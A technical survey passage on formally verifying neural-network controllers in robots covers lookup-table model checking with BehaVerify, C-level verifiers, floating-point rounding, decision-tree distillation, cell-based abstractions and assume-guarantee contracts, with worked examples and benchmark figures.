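If a network has only a few inputs and each input takes only a few values, an engineer can write a table that lists the network's output for every combination of input values. A model checker can then search that table together with the rest of the robot's software, without using the trained weights.

BehaVerify, the behaviour-tree checker that Henkel and colleagues compared with AS2FM, builds such tables automatically. Serbinowska and Johnson (2022), in *BehaVerify*, presented an early version that translated existing Python trees into models for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, but had no special support for neural networks. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (November 2026), in a paper also called *BehaVerify*, describe the current version, which lets parts of the tree call a network. The engineer writes the tree, the robot's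 surroundings and the properties in one file. BehaVerify then generates both the nuXmv model and Python code that can run on a robot through ROS, so nobody has to extract a model from finished code. The engineer still writes the function that sends each chosen action to the robot, and nuXmv does not check that function.

### A drone on a grid

The main example is a simulated drone that flies around obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The tree runs once per time step, called a tick:

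1. The tree checks whether the drone has reached its goal.
2. If it has, the tree requests a new goal and the drone stays where it is.
3. Otherwise, a neural network chooses north, south, east, west or no move.
4. After the tick, the drone moves one cell in the chosen direction, and any new goal appears. nuXmv considers every cell where it could appear.

BehaVerify models a whole tick as a single step, instead of using one step for each part of the tree that runs. On a 263-node test tree with no network, this cut the time for one check from 53 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

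The network takes four whole numbers as input: the drone's column and row, and the goal's column and row. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 units and replaces A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm. BehaVerify ran the network on all 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 inputs and wrote the resulting action for each into the model.

Serbinowska and colleagues trained two such networks. One chose the right action for every training example, and the other had an accuracy of 0.9995. The team checked that the drone never enters any of the 22 obstacles, and that it always eventually reaches its goal unless the goal is inside an obstacle.

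| Task | Accuracy 1.0 | Accuracy 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the model | 0.55 s | 0.54 s |
| Never enters an obstacle | holds, 0.87 s | holds, 0.95 s |
| Reaches its goal | holds, 9.24 s | fails, 33.15 s |

In the counterexample, the less accurate network keeps outputting an action that makes no progress, so the drone never reaches its goal. Hovering in a free cell for one tick is harmless, so the obstacle check passed. But because the drone's position and goal don't change, the network gets the same input at the next tick and outputs the same action again. One wrong row in the table therefore traps every flight towards that goal that passes through the cell. A test of the network on its own would count this as one mistake among thousands.

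The results are exact for these two networks but not for a real drone, which can drift or overshoot a cell. The model also assumes that every tick finishes instantly and that the surroundings don't change during a tick.

### Counting the rows

If a network has *n* inputs and input *i* can take *dᵢ* values, its table has

*d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *dₙ*

rows. Each extra input multiplies the length of the table by the number of values it can take.

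The network's size affects only how long it takes to fill in each row. The drone's network has about 9,000 weights. The walking policy that Kordos and colleagues describe has about 260,000, so each row would take roughly 30 times as much arithmetic. Filling in 10,000 rows would then take 2.6 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds. The finished table has the same number of rows either way, and nuXmv does not use the number of units in the network.

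*Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports timings consistent with this. On a small grid, checking the goal property with a table took about 0.2 seconds whether the network had 100 units or 300.

The inputs are a much bigger problem. The Go2 policy's observation includes 45 numbers besides the terrain heights. A walking policy that also received the body's velocity in three directions would have 48. If each could take 256 values, the table would have 256⁴⁸ = 2³⁸⁴ rows.

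| Inputs | Values per input | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (drone, 10 × 10 grid) | 10 | 10,000 |
| 4 (drone, larger grid) | 50 | 6,250,000 |
| 48 (walking policy) | 2 | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 48 (walking policy) | 256 | about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ |

The last table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (around 10⁸⁰), so no faster computer will make it possible. Rounding more coarsely does not help enough. With two values per input, a computer filling in a million rows a second would still need about nine years, and the policy would receive little more information about each joint than which way it was bent. At 256 values per input, even three inputs need 16.8 million rows.

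The robot also has to round its readings, because a table for whole-number positions doesn't show what the network does at position 3.5. If the node rounds every reading to a listed value before it runs the network, the table covers every input the network can receive. Otherwise, the table is an under-approximation.

The network's outputs must also be limited to a finite set of values. BehaVerify's tables record which of a few actions the network chose, but a walking policy produces a dozen or more joint targets, each with many possible values. By 2025, Serbinowska and colleagues had used only networks that choose among categories, and they reported very poor performance when they tried including real numbers in their models.

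Another way to shorten the table is to cover only a small part of the input range. Serbinowska and colleagues did this for part of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had trained networks to compress a lookup table, so tabulating the networks partly reverses that work. The study used five of these networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. Their inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The smallest test allowed 51 distances, three values for each angle and six for each speed, or 51 × 3 × 3 × 6 × 6 = 16,524 combinations. (The paper prints the distances as 9,975 to 100,025 feet, but only 99,975 to 100,025 gives this total.) nuXmv built and checked that model in about five seconds. With 456,775 combinations, building the model took nearly two minutes, and the team stopped the check after ten more minutes.

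The number of rows therefore does not fully determine the checking time. The larger drone grid had almost 14 times as many combinations, yet nuXmv proved in under 30 seconds that the drone never hits an obstacle. Serbinowska and colleagues suspect that ACAS Xu was harder because each of its five networks adds a separate table and all five set the same variable. Checking time also depends on the property, and on the larger grid the team gave up on the goal property after an hour.

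Tables suit networks that make simple, high-level choices. The learned Controller in the earlier HAROS example would need only 202 rows. If the network turned 57 into 58, the model would include that row, and nobody would have to write a rule about what Controller sends.

### Putting the layers into the model

BehaVerify also has symbolic modes, which encode the network's layers as formulas for nuXmv. Each layer becomes a set of weighted sums, and each unit that computes max(0, *x*) becomes a conditional that outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. No table is necessary, so the inputs can have large ranges. The engineer chooses whether the formulas use real numbers or whole numbers with a fixed number of bits.

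The checker then has to do the network's arithmetic, which the table avoided. Serbinowska and colleagues recommend these modes for large or continuous inputs but report results only for tables. The 2025 study timed an earlier method of this kind, which stores each number as a scaled whole number. With three decimal places, for example, 1.5 becomes 1500 and 0.32 becomes 320. Their product is 480,000, and dropping the last three digits gives 480, which stands for 0.48. The engineer has to provide enough digits, because a result that is too large overflows and makes the model wrong.

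| Hidden units | Goal property, with a table | Goal property, with layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 s | 54 s |
| 200 | 0.19 s | 97 s |
| 300 | 0.19 s | 154 s |

These networks had only four inputs, and the team left out a floating-point version because it was too slow. These figures are no evidence that nuXmv could handle a walking policy with 896 hidden units.

### Checking the network's C code

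Another option is a software model checker, which works directly on a program's source code and treats the program's inputs as unknown. Converters such as onnx2c can turn a trained network into a C program with the weights as constants, so the checker can in principle analyze it like any other code. The checker also accounts for the computer's arithmetic, including rounding.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check, which holds in 450 programs and fails in the other 462. One of the simplest programs takes any number *x* no greater than 0, computes max(0, *x*), and reports an error if the result is not 0. For most programs,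 the team established in advance whether the property holds by building the program so that the answer was known, finding an input that breaks the property, or trying every possible input. For the rest, they relied on the results of specialised network verifiers.

The team ran eight verifiers, using the versions entered in the 2024 SV-COMP, an annual competition for such tools. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

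| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly reported as safe | Wrongly reported as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. Otherwise, they ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error, or reported an unknown result. PeSCo's ten mistakes are the most dangerous kind because an engineer would take them as proofs. False alarms are easier to catch when the tool supplies the input that supposedly causes the fault, as CBMC does.

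Many false alarms came from functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent, which C programs take from a standard library. CBMC often lets such a function return almost any value. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of one such library to the programs, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while its correct answers fell only from 371 to 354.

The verifiers did best on single layers with at most ten inputs, solving 42% of the tasks on average, but averaged below 10% on every group of complete networks. The group closest to robot policies contains 296 properties of three control networks trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole, fly in formation and dock a spacecraft. These networks have four to eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units. CBMC solved 80 of the tasks, and the other seven verifiers solved none.

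Even these tasks are easier than checking a whole policy node. They concern one run of the network, whereas the drone's failure to reach its goal appeared only over a sequence of ticks.

Have newer versions improved? An earlier benchmark had a clear effect. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, tested six verifiers on 607 properties and found a high proportion of wrong answers, many of which the developers fixed before the 2024 competition. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined the competition in 2026, with a smaller effect. Manino and colleagues, who also help develop ESBMC, followed that tool over several years:

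| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The high score in 2023 was misleading because a faulty algorithm made ESBMC report many unsafe programs as safe. All ten of its mistakes in 2025 were of the same kind. The 2026 version made none, but it ran out of time on 798 of the 912 programs.

SV-COMP's overall ranking gives little guidance on neural networks. The 2026 edition used 36,402 tasks with C programs of many kinds (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). CPAchecker won the category for properties like those in NeuroCodeBench, ahead of a version of ESBMC (SV-COMP, 2026), but its 2024 version had solved only 37 of the 912 neural-network tasks.

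### When rounding breaks a proof

Most specialised network verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, with unlimited precision. A robot usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds after every operation, so a property can hold for the real-number function but fail for the program the robot runs.

Manino and colleagues show this with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of max(0, *x*):

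SoftSign(*x*) = *x* / (1 + |*x*|)

With real numbers, a larger *x* always gives a larger SoftSign(*x*). In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is smaller, at about 0.93749994.

The cause is the addition in the denominator. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart between 8 and 16, and twice as far apart between 16 and 32. The second input is 15 plus three of the smaller gaps. Adding 1 should give 16 plus three of those gaps, but no 32-bit number exists there, so the computer rounds up to 16 plus four. The denominator therefore grows by more than it should, and the quotient falls.

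A difference of 0.00000006 in a joint target would not make a robot fall. It can matter when two actions have almost equal scores, because rounding then determines which one the robot takes, or when a proof leaves no margin for rounding error. Suppose the H1 humanoid's network must keep its outputs between −0.8 and 0.8. If a real-number proof shows that they stay between −0.79 and 0.79, and a second proof shows that rounding can never change an output by more than 0.01, the property also holds on the robot.

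Different programs can also get different outputs from the same network because of rounding. In floating-point arithmetic, (*a* + *b*) + *c* may not equal *a* + (*b* + *c*), and software libraries add numbers in different orders. BehaVerify fills in its tables by running the network with a library called ONNX Runtime, so the tables include that library's rounding. If the robot uses another library, a few rows could be wrong.

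Manino and colleagues took 208 properties for which real-number verifiers had found a violation, converted them to C, and reproduced a violation in 206. This is reassuring about counterexamples, which anyone can rerun, but it is much weaker evidence about proofs, since a proof supplies no particular input to test.

The team could answer the question for a function with one 32-bit input by trying all 2³² values, about 4.3 billion. Two such inputs would have 2⁶⁴ combinations, over four billion times as many.

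### How hard is the general problem?

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output in a network whose units compute max(0, *x*). A proposed input is quick to check by running the network on it, but no known method decides quickly, for every network, whether such an input exists. A method that did would also quickly solve thousands of other problems believed to be hard.

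The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle of the type called 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and each clause lists three conditions of which at least one must hold. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Take the clause "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

max(0, *b* − *a* − *c*)

outputs 1 if the clause is violated, which happens only when *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. Otherwise it outputs 0. With one such unit per clause, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when every clause holds.

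The network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude values such as 0.5. Manino and colleagues do this by requiring *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) to be 0 for each input, which is true only at 0 and 1. (They replaced the test in the 2017 proof because every value between 0 and 1 passes it.) A tool that could always decide quickly whether these networks have a forbidden input could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

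This rules out an easy general method unless all those other problems are easy too, but a particular robot's network may still be easy to check. The hard cases need one input for every variable in the puzzle, and the drone's network has only four inputs.

It also doesn't explain why the C verifiers did so badly. NeuroCodeBench includes 96 networks built from logic puzzles with 5 to 144 variables. ESBMC solved all the tasks with five variables, four of those with eight, and none of the larger ones. Eight variables have only 256 combinations of true and false, which a short program could try in a fraction of a second, and solvers designed for logic puzzles routinely handle thousands of variables. ESBMC struggled because it had to reason about the puzzles as floating-point code.

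The number of hidden units matters a lot for methods that reason about layers instead of listing inputs. A unit that computes max(0, *x*) is either on and passes *x* along, or off and outputs 0. If the 896 hidden units in the Go2 policy worked this way, they would have up to 2⁸⁹⁶ on-off patterns. But within a small range of inputs, many units stay on or stay off, so a verifier has to consider both cases only for the rest. Specialised network verifiers use this fact. According to Manino and colleagues, they can handle networks with more than a million units when checking whether small changes to one input can change the network's decision.

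## Can an approximate finite model stand in for the network?

A walking policy has far too many inputs to list in a complete table, and a checker that has to do the network's arithmetic is too slow. An engineer can instead check a smaller model that behaves roughly like the network. The result applies to the robot only if the engineer knows how the model's behavior relates to that of the network the robot runs.

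Researchers have tried three kinds of smaller model: a simpler policy trained to copy the network, a division of the inputs into cells with proved bounds on each, and, for networks that read camera images, a table of measured error rates.

### Decision trees that copy a network

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether the distance is below 0.4 metres. Each result leads to another comparison or to an action. This makes the boundaries between actions explicit, as they often are in hand-written code, so a checker can analyse them directly.

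Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for training such a tree:

1. Run the neural network in a simulator and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Run the tree, and record each state it visits with the action the network would have chosen there.
4. Train a new tree on all the records, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds.
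5. Keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 is necessary because a tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visits. VIPER also picks training examples more often from states where a mistake is costly. The weight of a state *s* is

*V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the expected future score if the network chooses every action from *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected score if action *a* comes first and the network takes over afterwards. In the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes achieved a perfect score. An earlier method without these weights needed 7,967 nodes.

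The team then checked a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. The tree had played perfectly in simulation, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and misses the ball. Either adding one comparison to the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed the fault. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

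The original network did not lose from that starting position. Bastani and colleagues note that it may have other faults, which they had no way of finding. The counterexample and the later proof were both about the tree, so they use the tree as the controller and discard the network, and therefore don't need to argue that the two are similar.

A tree still needs a proof, because it can score well in tests despite rare faults. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six tree-based policies for balancing a pole on a cart, three of them trained with VIPER. All six had almost perfect average scores, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for the full 200 steps. One VIPER tree did fail, from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of revealing this. All six passed a ten-step check like the one in the 2018 study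 of this task.

When a proof fails, VESPA also tries to improve the tree by tracing each violation back to an earlier region of states and restarting training from there. On the cart, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, although the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. In a simpler task, where a car must climb out of a valley within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof covering every starting position, compared with 46 when training did not use the violations.

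These tasks have two to four state variables. Bastani and colleagues also trained, but did not verify, a tree for a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah. The tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

### Agreement on samples

Anyone who wants to keep the network has to show that it behaves like the tree. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried this with five simulated drones that search a 20 × 20 grid for targets and message each other. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 recorded situations. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found a 0.3% probability of a collision, below the limit of 1%.

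How much does this show about the networks? If the tree and the network disagree in a fraction *ε* of situations and a run lasts *H* steps, the paper's worst-case bound is

*p*(network) ≤ *p*(tree) + *H* × *ε*.

With *H* = 200 and *ε* = 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The total stays below 1% only if the tree and the network disagree in at most 0.0035% of situations.

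The team therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 simulated episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. This is good evidence about the networks, but it comes from testing, not from the PRISM result. The PRISM model and the simulation differed more on other properties. For example, the probability of reaching all three targets was 43.8% in the model and 48.2% in the simulation.

The PRISM model also contains estimates, because it describes the drones around each pair with statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. According to the paper's calculation for seven drones, errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points, so its claim that the total would still be well below 1% is wrong.

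A finite model can have a high agreement rate with the network and still differ from it in the one situation that matters. For example, suppose a wheeled robot's network takes as inputs the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, from 0 to 10 metres, and the obstacle's bearing *θ*, from −90 to 90 degrees, where 0 is straight ahead. The robot must never drive when *d* is below 0.4 metres.

- The tree stops if *d* < 0.4 and drives otherwise.
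- The network stops if *d* < 0.4 and the obstacle is more than 2.25 degrees to either side. Otherwise it drives.

They disagree only if *d* < 0.4 and *θ* lies between −2.25 and 2.25. If an engineer samples both inputs evenly, the share of such cases is

(0.4 / 10) × (4.5 / 180) = 0.04 × 0.025 = 0.001.

The tree therefore agrees with the network on 99.9% of samples, and model checking correctly shows that the tree satisfies the rule. But the two disagree whenever the robot drives straight at a post, because the bearing stays at 0 and the network never stops the robot.

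With 10,000 samples, the engineer would expect about ten disagreements and could find the fault by looking at them. If the strip were a thousand times narrower, the engineer would have a 99% chance of seeing none. If all 10,000 independent samples agree, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the disagreement rate is below about 0.03% for inputs drawn in the same way.

### State machines from networks with memory

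The trees above choose an action from the current inputs. A recurrent network also carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as a memory, so its action can depend on earlier observations. A finite state machine is a more natural copy of such a network than a tree is.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts state machines from networks that accept or reject sequences. It uses L\*, an older algorithm that learns a state machine from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a particular sequence, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed machine matches the network on every sequence. This is much harder to answer, and the paper does so approximately, by comparing the machine with a simplified finite version of the network.

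Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, used a different method for policies, inserting small networks that compress the memory and the observations into a few units, each of which can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the memory is compressed into *B* units, it has at most 3ᴮ states. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) explains that further training can recover performance lost in the compression. The method produces a table of the next memory state for each state and observation symbol, with an action for each state. A perfect Pong policy needed only three memory states and ten observation symbols.

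A model checker can search a machine of this size immediately. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapted the method to extract controllers for tasks with temporal-logic requirements. As with a tree, a proof about the extracted machine applies to the robot if the robot runs that machine. If the robot runs the original network, applying the proof again relies on the machine and the network agreeing on sampled inputs.

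A robot that runs the machine still needs the trained compression network to turn each observation into one of the ten symbols. The proof covers only what happens after that step, so it does not rule out a dangerous observation getting the same symbol as a harmless one.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

A bound that holds for every input in a region can rule out a narrow strip of bad behaviour that samples could miss. For example, the earlier one-unit network computes a speed *v* = 0.2 × max(0, 5*d* − 2). For every distance *d* between 0.5 and 0.6 metres, 5*d* − 2 lies between 0.5 and 1, so *v* lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The finite model can treat this range of distances as one cell and allow any speed between 0.1 and 0.2 there.

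Bounds for larger networks can be too loose. Suppose a network subtracts one unit from another, and both compute max(0, *d*). The difference is always 0. But if a tool bounds each unit separately over a cell where *d* is between 0 and 1, it finds only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the cell into ten equal parts narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1, but produces ten times as many cells.

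Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a model of this kind for networks that choose among a few actions:

1. Start with a box that contains all the starting states.
2. Bound the network's outputs on the box. If the network might choose different actions in different parts, split the box and try again.
3. When the network provably chooses one action throughout a box, use the equations of motion to calculate a new box that contains every possible next state.
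4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and mark any box that overlaps a failure state as a failure.

They tested this on a pendulum controller with three layers of 64 units, where each action had a 20% chance of happening twice. The model covered seven steps, grew to about 225,000 states, and took about 50 minutes to build and solve. The results showed that the pendulum cannot fail within those seven steps from some starting angles and speeds.

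Some policies choose actions at random with probabilities that the network calculates. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound these probabilities on each cell. The network gives each action *j* a score *zⱼ* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*pⱼ* = exp(*zⱼ*) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*zₖ*)).

An optimisation program finds the highest and lowest score each action can get anywhere in the cell. Combining an action's highest score with the lowest scores of the others gives an upper limit on its probability. (The paper prints 1 minus the lowest score for the other actions. For two actions that both always score 0, that formula gives a limit of 0.27, although the true probability is 0.5.)

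PRISM then searches for the combination of cells and probabilities that makes failure most likely. Bacci and Parker prove that the real probability of failing within *k* steps from any state in a cell is never higher than the probability the model gives for that cell. The table shows four results from an experiment in which a car had to avoid hitting the car ahead for seven steps.

| Cell shape | Allowed spread in action probabilities | Merges nested cells? | States | Upper limit on failure | Time |
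|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 62% | 29 min |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 8,395 | 17% | 64 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 24,184 | 4.0% | 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 min |

All four limits can be correct for the same policy, because the true probability may be anywhere from 0 to 3.1%. The higher limits come from coarser cells, which allow behaviour that the real car does not have. In another task, keeping a ball bouncing, analysis with rectangles gave a limit of 63%, while analysis with octagons proved that the policy never fails within 20 steps.

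This kind of model represents the network much more reliably than a tree does, because it provably includes everything the network can do. In the two-input example, any cell containing a distance of 0.3 metres and a bearing of 0 would have to allow the drive action, so the check could not pass. A successful check shows that the property holds for every starting state in the region, for the stated number of steps, provided the equations of motion also cover the real robot's behaviour.

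The number of steps is a serious limit. A walking policy that runs 50 times a second takes seven steps in 0.14 seconds. The number of inputs is also a limit, as it is for complete tables. The method needs only the cells the robot can reach, but the published examples have at most four state variables. Retraining changes the bounds, so the engineer has to rebuild the model.

### When the surroundings are already a finite model

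If someone has already written a finite model of the robot's surroundings, a tool can run the network on single states and needs no bounds. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for models written in PRISM's language. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for every new state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one and no choices remain. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of a failure.

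This chain contains only states that the policy can reach, whereas BehaVerify's tables list every combination of inputs. For a simulated taxi, the full model had 8,576 states and the chain had 252. In a collision-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had 119 million transitions and Storm ran out of memory. The chain had 29 million transitions. COOL-MC built it in about 52 minutes on a laptop, and Storm checked it in under four minutes, but the check failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

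As with those tables, the size of the network hardly matters, but the policy must have no memory, and its states and actions must be discrete. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) states these limits and extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random.

COOL-MC can also group states. If a taxi's fuel gauge reads the same at levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the network would choose at any of the three, and Storm calculates the best and worst outcomes.

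The chain uses the network's own decisions, so there is no need to argue that its policy resembles the network. However, the model of the environment may be inaccurate. Gross and colleagues assume no formal relationship between the PRISM model and the simulator in which the policy was trained. A robot that slips more often than the model allows can fail even though the check passed. A later paper on bridge maintenance, also called *COOL-MC* (2026), found a 3.55% probability of bridge failure under a trained policy. It recommends small hand-made models for debugging policies trained in larger or continuous environments, which is a more modest aim than proving them safe.

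### Replacing a camera with error rates

All these methods need a description of the possible inputs. For a laser scanner, an engineer can write "any distance below 0.3 metres" as a formula, but no such formula exists for images that show a runway or a person. The same runway gives different pixels at noon, at dusk, in rain or through a dirty lens, and a painted wall may give similar pixels without being a runway. A formula that matched exactly the right images would be a perfect image recogniser, so an engineer who had one would not need the network.

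An engineer can describe all images that differ slightly from a given photograph, but this covers only images close to the photographs in the collection. Alternatively, the engineer can leave the pixels out of the model and measure how often the network is wrong.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for the taxiing aircraft described earlier. Its network has 24 layers and estimates from a 360 × 200 colour image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and in which direction it points. The team divided the distance into five classes and the heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counted the mistakes. The heading results were:

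| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the PRISM model, a random choice with these probabilities replaces both the camera and the network. The rest of the closed loop consists of the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement. PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees.

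One path to failure shows how the calculation works. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The misreadings that make the controller turn right have a total probability of 26.6%. After that turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and points right. The probability of a misreading that causes a second right turn, which would take the aircraft past 35 degrees, is then 3.7%. The probability of failing this way in the first two moves is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

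The team also added a check on the network's internal values that rejects doubtful images, after which the system takes another image. The check accepted 82.1% of the images, and the headings were correct for 76% of these, up from 70% without the check. The aircraft stops the procedure after a set number of rejections in a row.

This model is a statistical estimate of how the real network behaves. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change, so error rates measured on sunny days cannot be relied on for a wet night. The model also draws each step's error independently of the last, whereas low sun might spoil every image for several seconds. Three consecutive rejections have only a 0.6% probability in the model (0.179³), but they could be much more common on a real taxiway.

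The measured rates are uncertain too. The network misread none of the 2,101 left-heading images as right-heading, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. The team calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but left out any misreading that never occurred in the data. Calculating the intervals was also slow. The tool for this could not get beyond four steps in two hours, while PRISM evaluated a 30-step model in under 0.1 seconds.

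A successful check therefore shows that failure is acceptably unlikely if the aircraft meets conditions like those in the test set, but not that it is impossible. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It builds a model of the vision system from sample runs, calculates the worst-case probability of meeting a temporal-logic property, and then tests whether the guarantee still holds on data from the place where the system will operate.

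## Can a contract on the network be proved and used in the system model?

A proof about a whole robot may need only one or two facts about its network. In the earlier example, a small network replaces the hand-written Controller, and the team wants to show that every command lies between 0 and 100. They only need to know that the network's output stays in that range whenever the speed from Teleop does. An engineer can prove this with a tool built for neural networks and add it to the system model as a rule about Controller, so the model checker doesn't need the network's weights.

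In assume-guarantee reasoning, each node has a contract, which is a guarantee that holds under a stated assumption. Engineers prove each contract by whatever method suits the node, then check the system using only the contracts.

### Dividing a rule between code and network

The HAROS plug-in assumes that Controller follows its rules. To prove this for a learned Controller, an engineer has to examine both the numbers the network computes and the code that runs the network, rounds its output to a whole number and publishes it.

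| Rule | Proof about the network | Proof about the code |
|---|---|---|
| Every command is between 0 and 100 | Output is above −0.5 and below 100.5 for every speed from 0 to 100 | Controller publishes only the rounded output |
| After a danger reading, commands are 0 until the all-clear | Output is above −0.5 and below 0.5 whenever the sensor value is 0 | Controller always uses the latest sensor value |
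| A command other than 0 repeats a speed from Teleop | Output is less than 0.5 away from Teleop's speed when all is well | Controller publishes nothing until it has received a speed |

A network that turns 57 into 57.6 fails the last test, because its error is 0.6. If every error is below 0.5, rounding restores the original whole number and the old rule holds exactly.

After retraining, the team has to repeat only the proofs about the network. If these succeed, the proofs about the code and the system remain valid.

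### Contracts for an inspection rover

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, apply assume-guarantee reasoning to ROS. They write contracts in first-order logic, which can express statements about every waypoint or some position. If a node has inputs *i*, outputs *o*, assumption *A* and guarantee *G*, its contract means

*A*(*i*) ⇒ ◇*G*(*o*),

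where ◇ stands for "eventually". To combine nodes in a row, the engineer shows that each node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption. It then follows that if the first assumption holds, the last guarantee eventually holds. Other rules cover nodes that branch, merge or form a loop.

| Step | How it is done |
|---|---|
| Reduce the ROS graph to the critical nodes | By hand |
| Write a contract for each node | By hand |
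| Combine the contracts into system properties | By hand |
| Verify each node | By hand or with tools, depending on the node |
| Generate runtime monitors from the contracts | Automatically |

The case study is a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. A sensor node labels each radiation reading green, orange or red. A decision-making node called Agent assumes that it receives one of these three labels and guarantees, among other things, that the rover returns to the entrance after an orange or red reading. The sensor node's guarantee implies Agent's assumption, so the two contracts are compatible.

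The team then checked each node in a different way:

- **Localisation:** they reviewed the code.
- **Navigation:** they ran 47 simulations.
- **Agent:** they used a model checker for programs of its kind.
- **Radiation sensor:** they wrote a proof by hand.

Some of these checks are much weaker than others. In the navigation runs, the rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its goal on average, which the team accepted because it was within their tolerance of 25 centimetres. But a contract has to hold on every run, and the worst run ended 43 centimetres from the goal.

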